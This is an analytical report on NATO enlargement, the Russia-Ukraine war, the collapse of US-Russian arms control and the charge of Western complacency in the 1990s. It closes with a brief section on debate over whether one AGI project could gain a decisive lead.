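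Madeleine Albright, by then secretary of state, argued in *Enlarging NATO* (1997), an article in *The Economist*, that a larger NATO would settle old quarrels, deter war and give investors confidence in the east of Europe, as the alliance had in the west after 1945. Supporters of enlargement feared that unprotected states between Germany and Russia would arm themselves or look for rival protectors, as in the 1920s and 1930s. They also thought it wrong to let Moscow veto the choices of countries it had dominated for forty years. Those countries wanted to join. In a Hungarian referendum in November 1997, 85% voted in favour, though only about half the electorate took part.

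Some evidence already supported Albright. NATO had told candidates to settle disputes with their neighbours, and in September 1996 Hungary and Romania signed a treaty confirming their border and protecting minorities. There was less evidence of a military danger from Russia. Its army had just lost a war in Chechnya, and Clinton had told Havel that Russia was no near-term threat. Supporters replied that this was the right time to enlarge, since admitting Poland during a crisis would be far more dangerous. Critics thought enlargement would itself increase the danger. The two sides disagreed about how much Russia's future hostility depended on what the West did. Kennan thought it depended largely on the West, while Wałęsa thought it hardly did, and events up to 1997 could not prove either of them right.

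Supporters and opponents of enlargement both knew that Russians disliked it. In October 1993 James Collins, then the senior American diplomat in Moscow, warned Secretary of State Warren Christopher that Russians would see any expansion that left them out as "neo-containment". By 1996 the large majority of deputies in the Russian parliament, from every party, had joined an anti-NATO group. Supporters expected the anger to fade if NATO offered Russia enough in return.

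Estimates of the cost also differed widely. In 1996 the Congressional Budget Office put it at between $61 billion and $125 billion over fifteen years, depending on how serious a Russian threat NATO prepared for. In February 1997 the Pentagon estimated $27 billion to $35 billion. It assumed that Russia would remain weak, which made enlargement more affordable but also weakened the case for doing it soon.

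### The Founding Act and the first new members

Yeltsin and Clinton met in Helsinki in March 1997 to settle the terms. Yeltsin still called enlargement "a mistake" (bne IntelliNews, *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*, 2024). He described the planned agreement with NATO as a "forced step" because he saw no alternative (National Security Archive, 2024). He also asked for something Gorbachev never had, a private promise that NATO would never admit former Soviet republics, especially Ukraine, and Clinton refused.

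The NATO-Russia Founding Act, signed in Paris on 27 May 1997, set up a Permanent Joint Council where the two sides would consult, but it gave Russia no veto over NATO's decisions. NATO's members declared that they had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory. They also said that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" they would rely on reinforcements instead of permanently stationing substantial extra combat forces there. Both statements were political and not legally binding. The second depended on conditions that NATO would judge for itself, and the Act did not define "substantial".

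In July 1997 NATO's leaders met in Madrid and invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. According to British papers reported by Declassified UK, Yeltsin had asked Clinton whether he should come, worried that Russians would accuse him of endorsing enlargement. He did not attend. The US Senate approved the three countries' membership in April 1998 by 80 votes to 19, and they joined on 12 March 1999.

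Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop the government's campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. It acted without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia would have vetoed the bombing. Russia suspended its participation in the Permanent Joint Council, where it could object to the war but not stop it.

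## 2007 to 2026: which problems returned, and how far the 1990s caused them

Relations between Russia and the West recovered within about three years of the Kosovo war. Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin at the end of 1999, helped the United States in Afghanistan after the September 2001 attacks. In May 2002 NATO and Russia set up a new joint council, and Putin said that Ukraine's relations with NATO were for Ukraine and NATO to decide. Moscow complained but did little when seven more countries, including the former Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, joined the alliance in March 2004. Any explanation of the later hostility also has to account for these calmer years.

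### From Munich to Georgia

Putin changed his tone on 10 February 2007, in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. He called NATO's enlargement a serious provocation and accused the United States of overstepping its borders in every way. The National Interest's *Newly Declassified Documents* (2017) quotes his question about 1990: "What happened to the assurances our western partners made?" Since 2002, the United States had invaded Iraq, left the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and proposed to put part of a missile shield in Poland and the Czech Republic. Protesters had overturned rigged elections in Georgia and Ukraine. Because oil prices were high, Russia also no longer needed Western loans. Whitmore dates the start of Russia's escalation to 2007, when Estonia suffered a cyberattack that he attributes to the Russian state.

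At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, President George W. Bush wanted to offer Ukraine and Georgia Membership Action Plans, usually the last stage before an invitation, but Germany and France refused. As a compromise, the leaders offered no plans and set no date, but declared that the two countries "will become members of NATO". This was close to the worst of both options, because Moscow now had notice that two of its neighbours would one day be under NATO's protection, while nobody was obliged to defend them until then. In Fearon and Powell's terms, NATO had announced a future shift in power and left Russia free to act before it happened.

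Russia and Georgia were at war four months later. On the night of 7 August, Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russian troops drove them out within days and pushed on into the rest of Georgia. An inquiry for the European Union, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, concluded in 2009 that Georgia had no legal justification for the attack, but that Russia had provoked Georgia for years and had gone far beyond reasonable defence. Russia recognised South Ossetia and another region, Abkhazia, as independent states and kept troops in both, which together make up about a fifth of Georgia's territory. It faced few consequences, and in 2009 the new American president, Barack Obama, set out to "reset" relations.

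### Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

Little came of the Bucharest promise at first. In 2010 Ukraine's new president, Viktor Yanukovych, signed a law barring the country from joining any military bloc. In a Pew survey published that year, 51% of Ukrainians opposed NATO membership and 28% favoured it.

The crisis that led to war in 2014 began over trade. In November 2013, under Russian pressure, Yanukovych backed out of an association agreement with the European Union. Mass protests followed, and he fled in February 2014 after dozens of protesters were shot dead. Within days Russian soldiers were taking over Crimea. Russia annexed it on 18 March and then backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, the industrial region in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine repealed its law on neutrality that December, and in 2019 it wrote the goal of NATO membership into its constitution.

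In December 2021, with a large Russian army near Ukraine's borders, Moscow sent the United States and NATO two draft agreements. According to the Associated Press's *Russia grasps US offer on European security to revive old demands* (2026), the drafts would have barred Ukraine, Georgia and every other former Soviet republic from joining NATO, and required the alliance to withdraw its troops from places where it had none in 1997. NATO rejected them. Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions on 24 February 2022, and Putin called the rejection his main reason.

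Two episodes from the first weeks of the invasion make that reason doubtful. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Putin's envoy, Dmitry Kozak, had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin had turned it down because he now wanted territory too. The Kremlin denied this. Then, in talks that led to a meeting in Istanbul at the end of March, Ukraine offered permanent neutrality in exchange for security guarantees from a group of states that would include Russia. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who studied the drafts for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, found that Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed. This would have given Russia a veto over help against a Russian attack, much as it had in the UN Security Council under the Budapest Memorandum. The talks failed that spring, for several reasons, and in September Russia declared that it had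 annexed four more Ukrainian regions, although it did not fully control them.

### Where the war and the talks stand

The war is now in its fifth year. In October 2026 Putin predicted that his army would soon take the rest of the Donbas. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that Russia's autumn offensive has not broken through. The heaviest fighting is over the small town of Dobropillia. Further north, the Ukrainians have pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months.

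American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange and little else. Russia still wanted the part of Donetsk region that Ukraine holds (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). On the second day its delegation refused to discuss territory or a ceasefire, according to sources cited in Meduza's *Russia refused to discuss ceasefire or territorial issues* (2026). It wanted to discuss the security of Europe as a whole. Its head, Vladimir Medinsky, compared the European order to a sick organism and Ukraine to a burst abscess (Meduza, *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement*, 2026).

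Russia has also revived its demands of 2021. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, told the Associated Press that they may be an exaggerated opening bid, and Alexei Naumov, a pro-Kremlin commentator, also saw plenty of room for compromise. But one of the demands would return NATO's forces to where they stood in 1997, the year of the Founding Act, so Moscow is still trying to reopen the settlement of the 1990s.

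The problem of guarantees has also returned. The American envoy Jared Kushner and the head of Ukraine's delegation reported progress on guarantees for Ukraine, while Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reported none. Neither negotiator has published any terms. Kushner says President Trump is open to "NATO-like" guarantees and believes Russia is comfortable with them. But Putin says Russia would treat any European troops in Ukraine as targets. Without foreign troops there, Ukraine would have to trust its guarantors to go to war after an attack had begun.

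European governments are working on a cheaper penalty, a "snapback" mechanism that would restore sanctions if Russia broke an agreement. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that they have also proposed working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees and European security. The mechanism would add a penalty that the Budapest Memorandum lacked, but Russia has already shown that it can fight for years under heavy sanctions.

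No date has been set for another round of talks. On 4 December, Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics", as Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Three days later, the Kremlin said it planned no new three-way talks before the end of the year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled.

### The end of the arms agreements

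The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 that each would dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium from its weapons programme. By the IAEA's measure, the combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 8,500 bombs. The two governments revised the plan in 2010 and agreed to burn the plutonium as reactor fuel.

The uranium purchase had worked because both sides earned money from it, but plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary fuel. The estimated cost of building the American fuel plant rose from under $5 billion to about $17 billion, and the Obama administration proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that buried plutonium could be dug up. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016 and said Russia would resume it only if the United States lifted its sanctions, paid compensation for them, and cut its forces in the countries that had joined NATO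 since September 2000. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

The arms control treaties ended one after another. START II, the 1993 treaty on long-range warheads, never took effect. The Russian parliament delayed ratifying it until 2000, as critics of NATO's enlargement had predicted, but Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile it prohibited.

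That left New START, which Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the limits. He later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

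New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted that the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. When the six months ended, there was no dialogue at all, according to a source quoted in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Washington had turned down Putin's offer because it wanted a better treaty that would include China.

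Russian officials blame the United States. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, complained in July that Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). The United States did refuse, but Russia had suspended the treaty three years earlier, and without inspections each side would have had to trust the other to keep to the limits.

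In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026)). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no negotiations. China still refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

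The 1990s explain little of this. Most of it is due to three later developments, namely missile defence, the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal. The conditions Putin set in 2016 show that NATO's enlargement had become part of the dispute over arms control, but he set them after the West had imposed sanctions over Crimea.

### The case that NATO provoked Russia

Mearsheimer, who had wanted Ukraine to keep its nuclear weapons, became the best-known advocate of the view that the West caused the conflict. He set it out in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014) and applied it again to the invasion of 2022. His argument has four premises:

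1. A great power will not tolerate a rival's military alliance on its borders, whatever the alliance intends.
2. Russian leaders said plainly that NATO membership for Ukraine was intolerable, and Western leaders knew this.
3. The West still tried to pull Ukraine out of Russia's orbit, through NATO, the European Union and support for pro-Western politicians, and after 2014 it armed and trained Ukraine's army.
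4. Russia used force to stop this, and would not have done so otherwise.

The evidence for the second premise is very good. In February 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, warned Washington that Ukrainian membership of NATO was the brightest of all red lines for the Russian elite, "not just Putin". The war in Georgia also fits the premise, because it began only four months after NATO's Bucharest summit.

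Finland's entry into NATO in April 2023 is a problem for the first premise. It more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Putin had said in May 2022 that Finnish membership posed no direct threat, though he warned against new military bases there. Finnish officials later reported that Russia had sent most of its troops near their border to fight in Ukraine. A government that feared an attack from NATO would be unlikely to leave that border so thinly guarded. Mearsheimer's defenders can reply that Russia had no troops to spare, and point out that it has been expanding its bases near Finland since 2024. They can also say that Ukraine matters more to Russia than Finland does. It surely does, but much of the reason is history and identity, which have little to do with NATO.

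Russia also turned hostile before Ukraine had any real path to NATO membership. In February 2014 Ukrainian law ruled out joining, most Ukrainians had not wanted to join, and the dispute was about a trade agreement with the European Union. Mearsheimer counts the European Union as part of the same Western policy, so his theory can account for this. But in that case, a promise to keep Ukraine out of NATO might not have prevented the war. The premise that Russia wanted a neutral Ukraine also fits badly with Putin's reported refusal of the Kozak deal and with the annexation of four regions, since annexing land is a poor way to make a neighbour neutral.

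Some of the Russian conduct blamed on NATO enlargement began before NATO had decided to admit any new members. Russian forces helped separatists in Moldova and Georgia in the early 1990s, and the Russian parliament declared the transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal in May 1992.

### The case that autocracy and empire did it

Michael McFaul, the American ambassador to Moscow from 2012 to 2014, answered Mearsheimer in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014 and developed the argument with Robert Person in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022). They argue that Russia's view of NATO as a threat depends on who governs Russia. In their view, a successful democracy in Ukraine would threaten the autocracy Putin built, because it would show Russians that they could have democracy too. They therefore expect Russia to become aggressive after democratic breakthroughs in neighbouring countries, whether or not NATO is expanding.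 They point to the protests in Ukraine in 2004 and 2014, and to those in Moscow in the winter of 2011–12, after which Putin became much more hostile to the United States.

McFaul's best evidence is the reset. Between 2009 and 2011, after three rounds of NATO enlargement, Russia signed New START, supported sanctions on Iran and let NATO send supplies for Afghanistan across its territory. McFaul could not remember NATO expansion coming up in Obama's talks with Russian leaders. But the reset is a weaker test than it seems. Obama was not pushing for Ukraine to join NATO and Ukraine had renounced membership, so Mearsheimer's theory also predicts good relations in those years.

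Autocracy does not easily explain Russia's objections to NATO enlargement, because Yeltsin also objected strongly, though he was friendly to the West and had won an election. Nor does it explain why Russia accepted Armenia's 2018 revolution, in which protesters brought down a government close to Moscow. Armenia remained in Russia's military alliance at the time, so Moscow seems to have cared more about the alliance than about the example the protesters set.

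Imperial ambition explains Russia's choice of Ukraine as a target better than autocracy does. In an essay of July 2021, Putin wrote that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. Yet Russia withdrew its troops from the Baltic states in 1994, and it recognised Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, in a treaty signed in 1997. Either its ambitions were much weaker then or it lacked the means to pursue them.

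If autocracy was the cause, the 1990s might still be to blame, because the depression turned many Russians against democracy. But Ukraine's official output fell even further than Russia's in that decade, and Ukrainians kept replacing their presidents through elections. Hardship probably made Putin's rise easier without making it inevitable.

### Whether a different enlargement would have helped

Mary Elise Sarotte takes a middle position in *Not One Inch* (2021), a history of the negotiations from 1989 to 1999. She accepts that Central European countries had good reason to want NATO's protection and a right to seek it, but she objects to how the alliance grew. The Partnership for Peace gave every country in the region some tie to NATO without drawing a new line across Europe, and it postponed the choice of full members. She argues that Washington gave up this flexibility while Russia's democracy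 was still fragile, by moving quickly to full membership for a few countries and setting no limit on later enlargement. This left Ukraine outside the alliance, with a security assurance but no ally.

This account fits the records of Clinton's talks with Yeltsin well, but it does not explain why relations were calm from 2000 to 2004. If the manner of the first enlargement had done lasting damage, Putin should have protested much more when NATO admitted three former Soviet republics. A longer partnership would probably also have eventually disappointed either Yeltsin, who wanted it instead of membership, or Wałęsa, who wanted membership soon.

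In *Reconsidering NATO expansion* (2018), the American political scientist Kimberly Marten asks how Russia's relations with the West would have developed in the 1990s if NATO had admitted no new members. She concludes that they would probably have soured anyway, because Russians resented their country's loss of status and the West would still have done other things they objected to, above all in the Balkans. The sharp fall in Russian opinion of the United States in early 1999 supports her conclusion. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in those months, but Russians had known for nearly two years that they would, whereas the bombing of Yugoslavia was new.

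Her counterfactual removes enlargement but leaves nearly everything else in place, which is its main weakness. If NATO had not been planning to expand, it might have been less ready to fight over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval. She also writes about the 1990s, but the most dangerous decision about enlargement was probably made in Bucharest in 2008. The leaders there could have offered Ukraine and Georgia a real path to membership, or said nothing about membership, without undoing anything agreed in 1997.

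Whitmore dates the Western mistake earlier and defines it much more broadly. In a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that favours a strong NATO, he argues that the West created the conditions for the crisis as it won the Cold War, by misreading Russia's intentions, neglecting the wishes of the other former Soviet states, and failing to see that hostile governments could exploit open economies and divided electorates. He sees the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the result of Moscow's long effort to restore its dominance over its former empire. He counts four "frozen conflicts" that Russia had created by then in Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine.

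Three of those four date from the early 1990s, which supports his claim that the warning signs were there from the start. But he also writes that Putin at first sought convergence with Europe, and that nothing in Russia's course was fixed. If so, a friendly Russia may have been a real possibility when Western leaders hoped for one in 1992 or 2001, and he would need to show what evidence available to them at the time ruled it out. American officials also spent three years on high-level diplomacy over Ukraine's nuclear weapons, so "neglect" is a poor description of that policy.

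NATO enlargement probably made Russians more hostile, and it gave Putin an argument that many of them accepted. The case that it caused the invasions is much weaker, because Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine but no neighbour that had joined NATO. That pattern fits an imperial aim at least as well as a defensive one, and suggests that NATO's guarantee deters attack.

| Problem in the 1990s | How it returned | Evidence that choices made in the 1990s caused the return |
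|---|---|---|
| No agreed place for Russia in European security | Munich speech in 2007, Georgia in 2008, demands of 2021 and 2026 | Moderate for Russian resentment, weak for the invasions |
| Assurances to Ukraine with no penalty for breaking them | Russia broke them in 2014 and 2022 | Strong that nobody was obliged to fight for Ukraine. Whether a guarantee would have deterred Russia is unknown, though no NATO member has been invaded |
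| Economic collapse and a fragile democracy | Putin's autocracy | Moderate for his rise, weak for his wars |
| Surplus weapons plutonium | Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and left it in 2025 | Weak. Rising American costs and the dispute over Crimea explain more |
| Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | New START expired in February 2026 | Weak. Missile defence, Ukraine and China's arsenal explain more |

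## Was the 1990s transition handled complacently?

Critics of Western policy in the 1990s often call it complacent, but they have different failings in mind. Sachs thinks rich countries gave Russia too little, Kennan thought NATO was ignoring how Russians would react, and Whitmore thinks Western leaders trusted Moscow too much. In this report, a government was complacent if it knew of a danger and could afford a remedy, but refused or delayed it because it thought it had already won. A government that held back for some other reason, such as an approaching election, may deserve blame, but not for complacency.

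### The mood after victory

The best-known statement of Western confidence dates from February 1989, before the Cold War ended, when Francis Fukuyama, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, gave a lecture in Chicago that became a famous essay. In *Have We Reached the End of History?* (1989), he suggested that the world might be seeing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. Following the German philosopher Hegel, he used "history" to mean a contest between ideas about how to organise society. He argued that fascism had lost its appeal when Germany and Japan lost the war, that hardly anyone in the Soviet elite still believed in communism, and that liberal democracy had no other serious rival. That July the *Washington Post* printed an adaptation, *The End of History?* (1989), and reported a lively debate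 from New York to London to Sydney. By then Fukuyama was deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff.

Fukuyama did not predict that wars or terrorism would stop, and he thought ethnic and nationalist violence might increase. He also doubted that Gorbachev's reforms would succeed. He wrote that the Soviet Union was "at a fork in the road" and could either follow western Europe or turn to a Russian ultra-nationalism whose supporters believed in it passionately. His expectations about foreign policy proved less accurate. He thought Hitler's defeat had thoroughly discredited the conquest of territory, and found it "curious" to assume that Russia without communism would go back to behaving as it had under the tsars. An official who read the whole essay would have had good reason to worry about which road Russia would take, but would have found no advice on how to influence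 the choice.

President Bush was more triumphant. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, he said in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (Bush, 1992) that "the cold war didn't end; it was won" and that Americans could now "look homeward even more". He also said that the world recognised a single preeminent power and regarded it "with no dread", because it trusted the United States to be fair and restrained.

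In the same speech, Bush warned that the United States had twice that century cut its defences after a war "as if the world were permanently safe", and must not do so again. He also said that too many people in too many countries had access to nuclear arms. To address this, he asked Congress to fund a missile shield, which would do nothing about stolen uranium. In his remarks on defence, he did not mention the $400 million that Congress had authorised late in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

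### The peace dividend

"Peace dividend" was the popular name for the money a government saves on defence when a conflict ends. In *Defense faces deep cuts*, Vinch (1992) described Bush as trying to maximise the "peace dividend" in that speech. Bush proposed to save another $50 billion over five years and promised to cut "this deep, and no deeper". Stars and Stripes (1992) reported that some experts thought even this was short-sighted and expected little tangible saving for taxpayers.

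The defence spending figures in the table come from the U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. The sums Congress approved for foreign aid and for Nunn-Lugar come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *International Affairs Budget Trends, FY1980-FY2000* and *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

| Fiscal year | Defence ($bn) | Foreign aid ($bn) | Nunn-Lugar ($m) | Nunn-Lugar as share of defence |
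|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 303.6 | 13.0 | – | – |
| 1990 | 299.3 | 14.1 | – | – |
| 1991 | 273.3 | 15.8 | – | – |
| 1992 | 298.4 | 13.3 | 400 | 0.13% |
| 1993 | 291.1 | 12.5 | 400 | 0.14% |
| 1994 | 281.6 | 12.2 | 400 | 0.14% |
| 1995 | 272.1 | 12.4 | 400 | 0.15% |
| 1996 | 265.8 | 11.1 | 300 | 0.11% |
| 1997 | 270.5 | 11.2 | 365 | 0.13% |
| 1998 | 268.5 | 12.6 | 382 | 0.14% |
| 1999 | 274.9 | 14.8 | 440 | 0.16% |

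The defence figure for 1991 is artificially low because it subtracts what allies paid towards the Gulf War. The last column compares money Congress made available with money the Pentagon spent. Using the same measure for both changes the share little. With the totals in *National Defense Budget Authority and Outlays for Defense Functions*, it is 0.15% in both 1995 and 1999. From 1997, adding the Energy Department's separate programme for guarding nuclear material raises the share to about 0.2%.

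Inflation hides most of the fall in defence spending. In constant 1996 dollars, the U.S. government spent $370 billion on defence in 1989 and $264 billion in 1999, a cut of 29%. If spending had stayed at the 1989 level, the government would have spent about $690 billion more over the next ten years, a rough measure of the peace dividend. Nunn-Lugar received $3.1 billion between 1992 and 1999, less than half of one percent of what the government saved on defence in those eight years.

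But most of the dividend came late. The saving was about $38 billion in 1992, when Gaidar most needed help, and did not pass $100 billion a year until 1996.

US foreign aid fell by 39% in real terms between 1991 and 1997, although a change in how the government accounted for loans exaggerates the drop. The early cuts were mainly in security aid, as Cold War conflicts wound down. Development aid held up while the United States opened programmes in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, until Congress cut it by 22% in 1996. Foreign policy as a whole kept about 4% of the money Congress votes each year until 1995, then shrank faster than other programmes. The early figures therefore do not show the United States withdrawing from the world as soon as it had won the Cold War. The later cuts look more like a withdrawal, but they came after the best time for economic aid had passed.

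### Judging without hindsight

It is fairer to judge the decisions of the 1990s by what officials knew at the time and what drawbacks the alternatives seemed likely to have than by their results, which depend partly on luck. Russia's invasion of Ukraine can make the decade look like a string of blunders, while the fact that no terrorist ever exploded a Russian bomb can make the worry about stolen uranium look excessive. The known results are also incomplete, because near misses, such as a theft that nobody noticed, usually leave no trace.

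A rough calculation is possible for nuclear custody. Suppose that a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $1 trillion. Spending another $400 million a year on Nunn-Lugar would then have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an explosion by 0.04 percentage points a year, or 1 in 2,500. Nobody in 1992 could have measured so small a change, but nobody could have been confident that the actual reduction would be smaller. The same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster, so it means little unless the precaution is likely to work. Here the precautions were fences, alarms and inventories, which have a long record of preventing theft.

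No similar calculation is possible for aid or NATO. In 1992 nobody could say how much difference $10 billion would make to Russian democracy, and in 1994 well-informed people disagreed about whether admitting Poland to NATO would make Europe safer or more dangerous. Because such decisions were made under this much uncertainty, a bad outcome is only weak evidence that they were careless.

### Nuclear custody

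The danger was publicly known. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001) quotes Nunn telling the Senate in November 1991 that the Soviet Union was "coming apart at the seams", and Lugar warning that people might seize, steal, sell or use nuclear weapons. Money was also available at first, but the government spent little of it. The first Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the programme's first year, about one dollar in every 10,000 of the defence budget. The Congressional Research Service found that after three years the Bush and Clinton administrations had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion available, and that the authority to spend $329 million of it had lapsed.

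The Bush administration did little to identify projects until Congress grew impatient, though it is harder to say why. According to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service, the administration thought the programme premature and believed the money would do more good in America's own defence programmes. Thinking it premature weeks after the Soviet state had disappeared comes close to complacency, but preferring to spend the money on American defence is a more ordinary bureaucratic motive.

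Some of the delay came from legal and practical obstacles rather than Washington's attitude. The United States needed a legal agreement with each country, and it signed those with Ukraine and Kazakhstan only in the last months of 1993. American negotiators often could not tell which officials had authority in the new states, and some Russians would not open nuclear sites unless Americans opened theirs.

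The Pentagon could have fixed its own procedures sooner, however. It used its standard contracting rules until early 1994, when it set up a separate office to speed up the work. No foreign government had prevented it from doing so in 1992. The sum it had committed to projects then rose from about $100 million to $434 million by around the end of 1994, though new agreements with Ukraine and Kazakhstan explain part of that increase.

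Nunn-Lugar is evidence both for and against the charge of complacency. A few senators and academics saw the danger, found a remedy and got a law passed before the Soviet Union dissolved, so not everyone in the West was complacent. But their success also strengthens the case against the rest of the government, because it showed that acting on what everyone knew was possible.

Money for guarding nuclear material continued to depend on how frightened officials in Washington were. In January 2001 an Energy Department task force called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material "the most urgent unmet national security threat" and recommended spending $30 billion over ten years, about 1% of the defence budget. The new administration of George W. Bush instead proposed cutting the department's programme for guarding the material to $138.8 million. The attacks of September 2001 showed how far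 terrorists would go, though they did not make the material any easier to steal. Congress then restored the programme's funding to about $179 million and added $120 million more.

Spending on all such programmes later passed $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). That would have been less than 0.4% of the defence budget in the mid-1990s. The charge of complacency is therefore strongest for nuclear custody, especially against the executive branch in 1992 and 1993.

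### Economic aid

Western leaders also knew that the Russian economy was in danger, because Sachs and several European governments kept telling them so, and even the most ambitious aid plan would have cost the G7 less than 0.2% of its income. The evidence about motive is more mixed. In January 1992 Bush told Congress that the economy was the main trouble at home, with unemployment too high and growth too low. He was facing an election against opponents who said he cared too much about foreign affairs, and many voters did not want to send money to a country that had recently pointed missiles at them. When Clinton debated Bob Dole in 1996, almost all the questions submitted to them were still about domestic issues, according to the History News Network. It also quotes Sachs, who said in 2000 that the West could have done far more and "chose not to do it". Sachs was accusing Western governments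 of unwillingness, which is not quite the same as complacency.

Doubts that aid would work were also reasonable. A finance minister deciding in early 1992 whether to send Gaidar billions could see that his government faced a hostile parliament and might not last the year. Gaidar was out of office by December. Russians also made some of the worst decisions themselves. No Western government designed the loans-for-shares sales, although the IMF kept lending while they took place.

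Still, victory in the Cold War probably made it easier to refuse Russia aid. Fear of communism had helped supporters of the Marshall Plan win over Congress in 1948, but supporters of Sachs's proposals had no comparable threat to cite in 1992. The IMF agreed one of its largest loan programmes for Russia in 1996, when a Communist might have won the presidency. Governments were more willing to fund Russia when they feared it than when it seemed to be on their side. Recession and the election explain why aid was unpopular in 1992, and complacency may help explain why so few leaders were prepared to argue for it anyway.

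### Russia's place in European security

Bringing Russia into the international community was a stated American aim. Shortly before he left office, Bush (1992) recalled telling a Texas audience in 1989 that the United States sought "the integration of the Soviet Union into the community of nations". But critics disagree about which danger his successors ignored. Kennan's warning called for more patience with Moscow and Whitmore's for less, so no single policy could have satisfied both critics.

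Whitmore's best evidence is an article that Thomas Graham, a political officer at the American embassy in Moscow, published in a Russian newspaper in November 1995. Graham described Russian politics as a struggle between clans, each with its own businesses, access to the media and armed men. Most Western analysts saw a struggle between pro-Western liberals and an alliance of communists and nationalists. Graham wrote that none of the clans was devoted to democracy, and he expected them to limit democratic freedoms. According to Whitmore, many specialists accepted Graham's account but Western policy hardly changed. He thinks Americans saw what they expected to see, because they assumed that communism had been the problem and that Russia would become a partner without it. He also cites Warren Christopher's praise for Yeltsin's "superb handling" of the crisis of October 1993, in which 147 people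 died.

That praise could have come from fear as easily as from confidence. Clinton's officials treated Yeltsin as the only available democrat because they feared whoever might replace him, and people who are sure of success do not usually depend so heavily on one man. Graham's analysis also came with no obvious remedy. If clans ran Russia, foreign governments could have lectured Yeltsin or given him less money, but they could not have removed the clans.

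Every option for NATO also had a serious drawback. Keeping Poland a partner rather than a member for longer would have left it unprotected, early membership angered Moscow, and admitting Russia would have given an unstable government a say in an alliance that decides by consensus. Many supporters of enlargement wanted it because they feared what Russia might become, so they were not complacent. The decision may have been mistaken, but officials argued about it for years and knew the objections.

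Complacency more fairly describes one belief behind the policy. This was the belief that Russian objections would matter little because Russia was weak and, as the Pentagon assumed in its cost estimate, would stay weak.

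## 2014 to 2026: the debate over a decisive AI lead and what follows it

Some people who expect AGI soon assume that the winner could gain a decisive lead and that its rivals would never catch up, much as the Pentagon assumed that Russia would stay weak. Sceptics expect rivals to catch up within a year or two, as they usually have with other technologies.

### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead depends mostly on how fast AI improves. He expected the leading project to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, like the leaders of many earlier technology races. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leader would complete that transition before the runner-up had begun it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together,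 and none could dominate the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that copies of it could then do about a decade of AI research in a year. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superhuman AI could be as decisive as the technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of about 100 hours. He wanted the US government to take charge of AGI development and keep its secrets from China.

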